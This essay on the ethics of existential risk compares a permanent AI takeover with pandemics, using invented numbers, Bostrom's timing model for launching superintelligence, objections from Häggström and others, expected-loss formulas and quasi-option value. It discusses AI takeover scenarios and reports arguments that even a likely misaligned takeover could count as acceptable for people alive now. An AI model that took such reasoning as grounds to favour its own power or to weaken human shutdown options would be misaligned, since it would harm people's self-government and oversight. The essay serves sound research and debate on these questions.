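On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. An AI takeover would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed without it. If those people have lives worth living, the takeover hasn't made them worse off. So on this view, whether the takeover is permanent matters very little once everyone now alive has died.

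Some person-affecting views hold that creating a happy person isn't good but creating a miserable one is bad. Anyone with this view would still rank a permanent regime that kept people suffering among the worst possible outcomes.

The next table uses invented numbers to show the rankings. The lives of everyone now alive count as 1, and the whole future under human control counts as either 1,000 or 0. The table assumes that humanity has a 99% chance of recovering from the plague that kills half of humanity, and that every takeover is permanent. The figures are losses, so higher is worse.

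| Outcome | Only people alive now | Future counts, AI-run future worthless | Future counts, AI-run future 90% as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plague kills half | 0.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Takeover kills half | 0.5 | 1,000.5 | 100.5 |
| Takeover kills nobody | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Plague kills everyone | 1 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Takeover kills everyone | 1 | 1,001 | 101 |

If only people alive now count, a plague and a takeover that kill the same number of people are almost equally bad. The takeover is slightly worse because its survivors lose their say in how the world is run, but their loss is the same whether the regime lasts a century or forever.

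If future generations count and an AI-run future is worthless, permanence matters far more than anything else. The takeover that kills nobody is then about 95 times as bad as the plague that kills 4 billion people. If an AI-run future is instead nearly as good as a human one, the worst outcome is the plague that kills everyone, because it leaves nobody to build anything unless another intelligent species evolves.

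### Caution without future generations

The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that possible future people have no moral claim on us. The EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* points out that even on such views, an existential catastrophe could be among the worst things imaginable, because it would cut short the lives of everyone alive.

Lewis makes the same case with numbers. When he wrote, 7.6 billion people were alive, so reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 7,600 lives on average. He argues that even fairly small reductions could be highly cost-effective by the standards people apply to other ways of saving lives.

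One reader replied that this understates the case, since most measures against an extinction-level pandemic would also help against one that kills 100 million people. The tournament forecasts support this point. Taken at face value, the superforecasters' medians imply about 800,000 expected deaths from engineered pathogens that cause extinction, and at least 6 million from those that kill at least a tenth of humanity without causing extinction. For AI, the corresponding figures are about 30 million and at least 14 million. Someone who cares only about people alive now should therefore worry mostly about non-extinction pandemics, but for AI may still have to worry mostly about extinction.

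Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to longtermism. They also object that the longtermist argument would require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which no democratic government could ask of its voters. In their view, a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one.

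Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can place a high value on reducing catastrophic risk even when it counts only people alive now. Suppose a programme lowers by a tenth of a percentage point the chance that all 340 million Americans die in the next decade. It would save 340,000 lives on average. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US agencies use when they assess safety rules, the programme would be worth $3.4 trillion.

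This method works much better for plagues than for bloodless takeovers, because agencies have no standard monetary value for a country's ability to govern itself. Economists could ask people what they would pay to keep it, but a policy built mainly on the value of lives saved would still tend to neglect permanent disempowerment.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive now

Counting only existing people can also support taking enormous risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets aside future generations and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence developed. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves radically.

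His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and live for another 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would give 33%.

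But people don't have to choose between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk each year, while people go on dying of other causes as they wait. From his equations, the risk at the best moment to launch is

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. At that point, another year's research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people who would have survived the launch would die while waiting.

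The starting risk affects how long people should wait, but not the risk level at which they should launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they should wait 9.4 years. At the same rate, they should launch at once if it starts below 19%. Slower progress makes the acceptable risk higher, because waiting reduces the risk by less. The acceptable risk is about 69% if the risk falls by 1% a year and about 3% if it halves every year.

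Bostrom also tries more realistic assumptions. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, they should never launch when the risk is 50% and research can't reduce it. In another version, life after superintelligence is twice as good, but each extra year of a very long life adds less than the one before. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people in this version should wait 8.4 years and launch at a 21% risk.

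He summarises the practical upshot as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The paper departs furthest from longtermism in how it treats an AI takeover. Bostrom defines the risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. He notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so even a 100% chance of misalignment could plausibly be tolerable. If a takeover killed half of humanity and the rest lived 1,400 more years each, the average would be 700 years, far more than the 40 people would have without superintelligence. A permanent loss of human control could therefore count as an improvement, whereas a plague would kill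 people without lengthening the survivors' lives.

However, very long lives would give people alive now a reason to care about permanence. Someone who expects to live for 1,400 years has a strong interest in whether an oppressive regime lasts 50 years or 1,000. Assigning a lower value to each year of life could account for this, but Bostrom's timing tables cover only lives that are equally good, twice as good or ten times as good as today's.

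### Objections to the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's welfare but mostly ignores what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after them, and Häggström thinks few would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He also finds it irresponsible to publish the calculation for existing people first and leave future generations for later work that may come too late.

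Bostrom replied to similar criticism online that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. He said it may be one part of a more complex view, and that studying each part separately can be useful. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but readers could easily remember the surgery comparison and forget that it counts only existing people, so Häggström has good reason to worry about how policymakers will use the paper.

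Another reader based an objection on Bostrom's definition of the risk. In Bostrom's simplest model, killing 97% of humanity and giving the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets the extra years. Most people would find the first option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the second, since the survivors could repopulate the world.

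Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people in a lottery and allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery leaves some people dead and others with very long lives, which an egalitarian would dislike. These replies explain why someone might reject the lottery, but they do less to defend taking the 97% risk, because launching a system that will probably kill everyone is much closer to killing people than to letting them die. The objection also raises Parfit's comparison again, because the model treats the certain death of 97% of people as no better than a 97% chance of extinction.

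A small concern for future generations considerably lengthens the wait before launch. One commenter considered people giving up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this would let them wait nearly 20 years instead of nine, reducing the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

### Who guides the future

Longtermists agree that the future matters enormously, but they disagree about whether an AI takeover would destroy its value. In comments on Hutchinson's essay, MacAskill argued that AI would still spread to the stars in essentially every case where it disempowers humanity. On this view, AI safety work affects who guides the future but has little effect on whether there is one. He thought there was a less than 1% chance that any event by 2100 would stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars, but a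 more than 50% chance that some event by then would meaningfully change how good the long-term future is. A commenter asked whether the 1% accounts for mirror life or other destructive technologies that people might invent in the next 75 years.

Whether an AI-run future would be worth anything depends on what the AI systems are like. They might have lives as good as ours if they have experiences and care about one another, but if they feel nothing and fill galaxies with machinery that benefits nobody, the result might be no better than empty space. One reader of Bostrom's paper thought a universe remade according to unrecognisable values would look like a horrible scar.

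Another commenter, replying to Hutchinson, called it speciesist to assume that nothing could be better than humans, and asked what would have happened if Neanderthals had stopped evolution at themselves. The fact that humans turned out to have lives worth living doesn't show that whatever replaces us will. An AI that took power by force would also have shown that it puts its own aims above the interests of others, which is some reason for pessimism about the world it would create.

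This disagreement can change how a takeover compares with a plague that kills everyone, as the earlier table shows. It is much less likely to change the comparison with a plague that humanity would probably survive. Using the same invented numbers, a takeover that kills half of humanity remains worse than a plague that kills half unless the AI-run future is worth at least 99% of the human one.

A few people reach the opposite ranking for a different reason. One commenter noted that if most wild animals have lives worse than no life at all, the worst catastrophe might be one that kills only humans, since the people who died might have reduced the animals' suffering. Someone who believes this could consider a pandemic that kills only humans worse than an AI that wipes out all sentient life. The commenter was far from confident that wild animals' lives are that bad.

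Hutchinson reports that longtermists have recently shifted their focus from extinction to risks such as extreme concentration of human power. Alignment looks more promising than it once did, because current AI systems can work out what people want from short, vague requests. AI progress has been fast enough to outpace governments but gradual enough for ambitious people to plan how to take control of it. US politics also seems worse prepared for powerful AI than many had expected.

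Hutchinson suspects that some of the change has weaker causes. Concentrated power is a more familiar worry than extinction, so it helps hold together a broad coalition, and turmoil at OpenAI made the danger vivid. One commenter suggested that people may have become more demanding about what counts as a good future. Preventing extinction is nearly all that matters if most futures in which humanity survives are close to the best possible, but improving those futures may matter more if most of them miss nearly all the value they could have had. Hutchinson replied that this argument was already circulating in the late 2010s, so it doesn't easily explain a recent change.

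MacAskill also asked 16 people at the February summit on existential security where a talented person should work. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth. The ranking reflects where one more person would do the most good, not how severe each risk is. MacAskill estimated that this community gives AI safety 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as it gives concentration of power, so concentration of power could rank first even if it were less dangerous.

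### How much future there is to lose

Longtermists often assume that a humanity that survives the next century will have a vast future. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that, with at least 10^16 future lives at stake, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives:

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8.

Thorstad objects that this is a reduction in cumulative risk over the whole future. People today can mostly affect the risk in their own century, and their descendants would have to survive every later one. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years, or 10 million centuries, humanity would have to keep its average risk below about two in a million per century.

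A summary of his argument on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, gives the simplest model. Humanity faces the same risk r in every century, and each century it survives has value v. From the start of any century, the expected number of centuries humanity survives is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + ... = (1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four. Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving it rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v/r, which includes this century and all the expected later ones. The gain is

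f × r × v/r = f × v.

A higher risk gives people more to prevent now, but it also leaves less future to save, and these two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only the value of one century.

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. If humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and the risk later falls to 0.01% per century, surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth then gains

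0.1 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 200 centuries,

compared with a tenth of a century in the constant model. Longtermists therefore need evidence that the risk will fall very low and stay there, as well as evidence that it is high now.

Some expect settling other planets to lower the risk of extinction, since no single disaster could then reach everyone. But a commenter on Hutchinson's essay pointed out that whatever protects humanity might protect its institutions and ideas too. If so, the change that makes preventing extinction so valuable would also make a bad regime harder to remove. Another commenter worried that the values behind the first missions could shape everything that follows. Hutchinson replied that later, faster probes might overtake the early ones.

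Thorstad's argument narrows the gap between a permanent takeover and a recoverable plague but doesn't close it. Suppose the future is worth four centuries instead of 1,000, and each century counts as 1, the same as the lives of everyone now alive. If an AI-run future is worthless, the loss is 4.5 from a takeover that kills half of humanity and 0.54 from the plague that kills half, so the takeover is still about eight times as bad. A takeover that kills nobody would be less bad than that plague only if the whole future counted for no more than about half as much as the people alive now.

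## Combining deaths, irreversibility and probability in one comparison

A takeover that would be 95 times as bad as a plague may still deserve less attention if it is much less likely to happen. One formula combines probability, deaths and permanence:

expected loss = p × (D + u × V)

Here p is the probability of the event, D is the number of people alive now it would kill, and u is the chance that humanity's prospects never recover. V is the value of those prospects measured in present lives, so a V of 8 billion means losing the whole future would be as bad as killing everyone alive today. The right size for V depends on how much future generations count.

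This builds on the earlier formula p × (1 − Q), where 1 − Q plays the same role as u. Sienicki and Sienicki calculate only the probability of a permanent loss, while this version also includes deaths and the value of what is lost. It also applies to gradual disempowerment, where D may be zero and only p × u × V remains.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Pandemic | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
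| p | 10% | 2% |
| D | 2 billion | 4 billion |
| u | 1% | 90% |

If V is zero, the expected loss is 200 million lives from the pandemic and 80 million from the takeover, so the pandemic is 2.5 times worse. The two are equal, in billions of lives, when

0.2 + 0.001V = 0.08 + 0.018V

V = 0.12 / 0.017 ≈ 7.1.

That is slightly fewer than the number of people alive. On these inputs, anyone who thinks the whole future matters at least as much as the present generation should therefore rank the takeover as worse.

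If AI successors would preserve nine-tenths of the future's value, a permanent takeover would destroy only a tenth of V. This has the same effect as lowering u from 90% to 9%, and it raises the break-even point to 150 billion lives, about 19 times the present population.

| V, in present lives | Loss from pandemic | Loss from takeover, u = 90% | Loss from takeover, u = 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 80 million | 80 million |
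| 8 billion | 208 million | 224 million | 94 million |
| 100 billion | 300 million | 1.9 billion | 260 million |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 billion | 18 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 10^16 | 10 trillion | 180 trillion | 18 trillion |

### Which input matters most

The next table shows where the break-even point moves if one input changes and the others stay the same. It starts from 7.1 billion.

| Input | Halved | Doubled |
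|---|---|---|
| Probability of takeover | 20 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Probability of pandemic | 1.1 billion | 20 billion |
| Deaths from pandemic | 1.2 billion | 19 billion |
| Deaths from takeover | 9.4 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Takeover's u | 15 billion | Impossible (6.3 billion at 100%) |
| Pandemic's u | 6.9 billion | 7.5 billion |

The two probabilities have the largest effect here, but people disagree about some inputs by much more than a factor of two. They disagree most about V, which is zero for someone who counts only people alive now and at least 10^16 on Bostrom's estimate. Over that range, the takeover goes from 0.4 to 18 times as bad as the pandemic.

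Above about a trillion lives, V stops making much difference, because both losses grow almost in proportion to it. The ratio between them then depends on the chances of permanent loss:

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.01) = 18.

At this end of the range, the pandemic's u matters as much as any other input. Doubling it from 1% to 2% halves the ratio to 9, although the same change hardly moved the break-even point. If u reached 18%, the pandemic would be worse whatever the value of V. Estimates of the probability of recovery after a collapse range from 10% to 99.99%, so people who care most about the distant future have a strong reason to study how well survivors of a plague would rebuild, as well as whether a takeover would last.

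### Keeping choices open

Another reason to avoid steps people can't take back is that they might later learn something that would have changed their decision. Arrow and Fisher developed this idea for decisions about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry reached it independently the same year. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision.

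The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that people can either keep or clear for farming. To put simple numbers on this, suppose the farmland would be worth 10 in each of two decades. The forest is worth 4 in the first decade. In the second it is worth 25 if its plants turn out to yield medicines and 1 if they don't, with equal chances. Clearing it now is worth 20, and a promise to keep it forever is worth 4 + 13 = 17, so clearing looks better. But people could also keep it for a decade, find out about the plants and then decide:

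4 + 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 10 = 21.5.

Waiting is now the best choice, and its quasi-option value is 1.5. The gain requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a real chance of learning. Waiting would gain nothing if nobody would know more about the plants in ten years.

The same reasoning affects how much a permanent takeover costs. Suppose a future under human control is worth 100, and one that AI systems run is worth either 150 or 10, with equal chances. The AI-run future is worth 80 on average, so a permanent takeover seems to cost 20. But if people kept control until they knew which it was, they could hand over power in the good case and refuse in the bad one. Their position would be worth

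0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 100 = 125,

and the takeover would cost 45, more than twice as much. So even someone who thinks AI systems might run the world better than people has a reason to avoid an irreversible takeover. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2013. Since people may not yet know which outcomes would be best, he saw great value in preserving their ability to recognise good ones and steer towards them. The argument assumes that people would learn the answer and then act on it, which is optimistic.

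In *Irreversibility*, the Harvard legal scholar Sunstein (2010) notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time moves only forwards. When people give irreversibility special weight, they may mean that flexibility is valuable, as in the forest example, or that some losses are so distinctive that nothing could replace them. The end of human self-government could be a loss of both kinds.

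Sunstein's irreversible-harm principle rests on the first reason. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. For AI, that might mean maintaining power stations that can run without AI, or keeping the legal and technical means to shut AI systems down. These options cost money every year, and the principle doesn't require buying them at any price.

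### Waiting can be irreversible too

Caution can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD points out that climate policy involves two irreversibilities. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, and warming that happens during a delay may be impossible to reverse. Delaying AI also causes irreversible losses if people die of diseases that it would have cured.

The expected-loss formula can include both sides. Suppose a one-year pause would lower the chance of takeover in the example from 2% to 1.5%. It would avoid an expected loss of

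0.005 × (4 billion + 0.9V),

or 20 million lives plus 0.45% of V. At the death rate Bostrom uses, about 62 million people would die during the pause. If superintelligence would have prevented every one of them from its first day, the pause is worthwhile only when V exceeds about 9.3 billion. If it would have prevented a quarter of them, the pause is worthwhile even when V is zero.

The case for waiting also depends on where new information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences of development over time, whether or not development went ahead. Some facts about advanced AI may be impossible to learn without building it, and safety researchers might learn very little during a pause that also stopped them from studying new systems. This favours pausing once there are systems to study but while people can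 still switch them off.

A permanent ban on AI would also close off choices. Bostrom counts a stable world regime that blocked further technological progress as one way humanity could lose its prospects for good. People who reject AI on grounds of irreversibility therefore also have to ask whether later generations could lift the ban.

### Grids and plots

Bostrom's 2013 paper accounts for permanence without a formula, by placing risks on a grid. One axis is scope, from a single person to almost all future generations, and the other is severity, which can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. Losing one hair is personal and imperceptible, while a genocide is local and crushing. Existential risks are crushing and affect almost all future generations. Showing probability would require a third axis. Grey and Segerie reuse the grid for AI.

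The grid distinguishes deaths from duration, but a comfortable takeover is hard to place on it. Bostrom defines crushing harm as death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. People living well under AI rule may suffer neither, even though his definition of existential risk can include their situation. IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* also points out that the scope axis first measures space (a person, a region, the world) and then switches to time. A harm that affected one valley forever would have no obvious place on it. The formula avoids this problem because D and u are separate inputs.

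Stix and colleagues drew a plot specifically for loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Of these 12, four end in human extinction, two are engineered pandemics, and two are failures of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cyberattack, an economic crisis and a case of mass manipulation.

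Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both of their axes, severity and persistence, so every scenario has the same score on each. They reasoned that harms which take longer to stop usually cost more, and they invite other researchers to find better measures. The two axes seem to be what a comparison of deaths and permanence needs, but until someone finds better measures, the plot can't show a case where severity is high and persistence is low, such as a plague that kills many people but ends quickly.

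Persistence in their sense also differs from recoverability. They compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, which doesn't include standing the fallen dominoes back up. A plague could therefore have low persistence even if the survivors never rebuilt.

The scale also compresses differences because it is logarithmic, with $1 at 0 and extinction, counted as a $550 trillion loss, at 100. A $30 billion disaster scores about 71. Extinction costs roughly 18,000 times as much on these figures, but its score is only 1.4 times as high. The plot is useful for sorting scenarios into rough groups, but multiplying its scores by probabilities would greatly understate the risk of extinction relative to smaller disasters.

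### Priority rules

Another approach is to give one outcome priority over all others. Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, people who want to benefit humanity should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In the example, ranking the events by p × u puts the takeover first, at 1.8% against 0.1%. The comparison doesn't use the size of V or the number of deaths. Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb.

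Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a case where the Maxipok rule goes wrong. Terrorists have weapons that create a 1% chance of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also permanently make the future 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the world government, because it removes the extinction risk.

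According to Forethought, maxipok would be justified if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. The possibility of a permanent dictator makes this doubtful, because the value of the resulting world could fall almost anywhere between those extremes, depending on what the dictator wanted. The formula also covers such cases if u is the expected share of the future's value lost, as in the earlier example where AI successors preserved nine-tenths of the value.

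A stricter rule would give absolute priority to avoiding extinction. Under this rule, a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the chance of extinction would outrank saving a billion people for certain. Even if V is 8 trillion, that reduction is worth only about eight lives. The rule would also leave out a permanent takeover that spared everyone, unless it gave the same priority to avoiding permanent disempowerment.

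### Tiny probabilities and huge values

The formula can produce strange results of its own when V is enormous. With V at 10^16, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity has an expected loss of 10 million lives. It would outrank a war with a 10% chance of killing 50 million people, even if the only evidence for the extinction risk was a speculative story. Bostrom also gives a far larger figure, 10^52 lives, for a future that includes digital minds. With a V that size, almost any risk of extinction would outrank almost any ordinary disaster.

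One response is to cap the value assigned to the future. Forethought discusses theories in which extra happy lives add less and less, so that total value never passes a ceiling. These theories fit a common intuition that hardly anyone would exchange a guaranteed future of 100 billion free and happy people for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If V can't exceed a trillion, the expected loss from the one-in-a-billion event is only about 1,000 lives. But the ceiling is a moral judgement, and choosing it to avoid unwelcome answers would defeat the purpose of the calculation.

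Very small probability estimates are also unreliable because, as Bostrom describes, most of the risk can come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate.

This objection mostly does not apply to the comparison of the pandemic and the takeover, because the probabilities are 10% and 2%, and the V at which the takeover becomes worse is smaller than the present population.

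### Invented precision

A more serious problem is that nobody has measured most of the inputs. According to a forum summary, *More Everything Forever*, a book critical of longtermism, complains that such arguments are too sensitive to their assumptions to be reliable. The tables above support part of this complaint, since halving one probability moved the break-even point from 7 billion lives to 20 billion.

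A more honest way to use the formula is to look for the ranges in which the ranking stays the same. Keeping the other inputs from the example:

| Chance of takeover | Which is worse |
|---|---|
| Below 0.11% | Pandemic, whatever V is |
| 0.11% to 5% | Depends on V |
| Above 5% | Takeover, whatever V is |

If AI successors would preserve nine-tenths of the future's value, the lower limit rises to 1.1%. Two people who put the chance of takeover at 6% and 15% can agree on the ranking without settling that difference or agreeing about future generations, but if their estimates were 1% and 3%, they would need to discuss V.

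Combining good estimates can still give a wrong result. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment, because the same conditions can cause more than one of them. If those chances are 99%, 90% and 80%, multiplying gives a 71% chance of avoiding all three. The true figure could be anywhere from 69% to 80%, so u, the chance of at least one of them happening, is between 20% and 31%.

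Multiplying an average u by an average V can mislead in the same way. A stable world might have both a longer future and regimes that are harder to remove. Suppose there is an even chance that u is 90% and V is 1 trillion, or that u is 10% and V is 10 billion. Multiplying the averages gives a loss of about 250 billion lives, but the correct average loss is about 450 billion.

### Counting permanence twice

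The u × V term in the formula already accounts for permanence, so an analyst who also doubles the takeover's total because takeover is irreversible counts permanence twice. In the example, doubling the total lowers the break-even point from 7.1 billion lives to 1.1 billion, the same effect as doubling the probability of takeover. Multiplying together the two scores in Stix and colleagues' plot would be a similar mistake, since both come from a single estimate of cost.

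Quasi-option value is also easy to count twice. The OECD explains that it is the gain from making a decision in the right order, with the chance to learn included, so it shouldn't be added to the other benefits as a separate one. The figure of 125 in the earlier example already rests on the assumption that people would learn and choose well, so adding a bonus for flexibility would count that gain again. Even where quasi-option value should be counted, it may be small. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that it mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly.

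Extra weight for irreversibility is legitimate when it represents something the other inputs omit. For example, V may cover only the welfare of future people, while self-government also matters for its own sake. The formula also gives no weight to a tyranny that lasts 10,000 years and then ends, because humanity's prospects eventually return. An analyst who cares about either can add a separate term for it and state its size so that others can challenge it.
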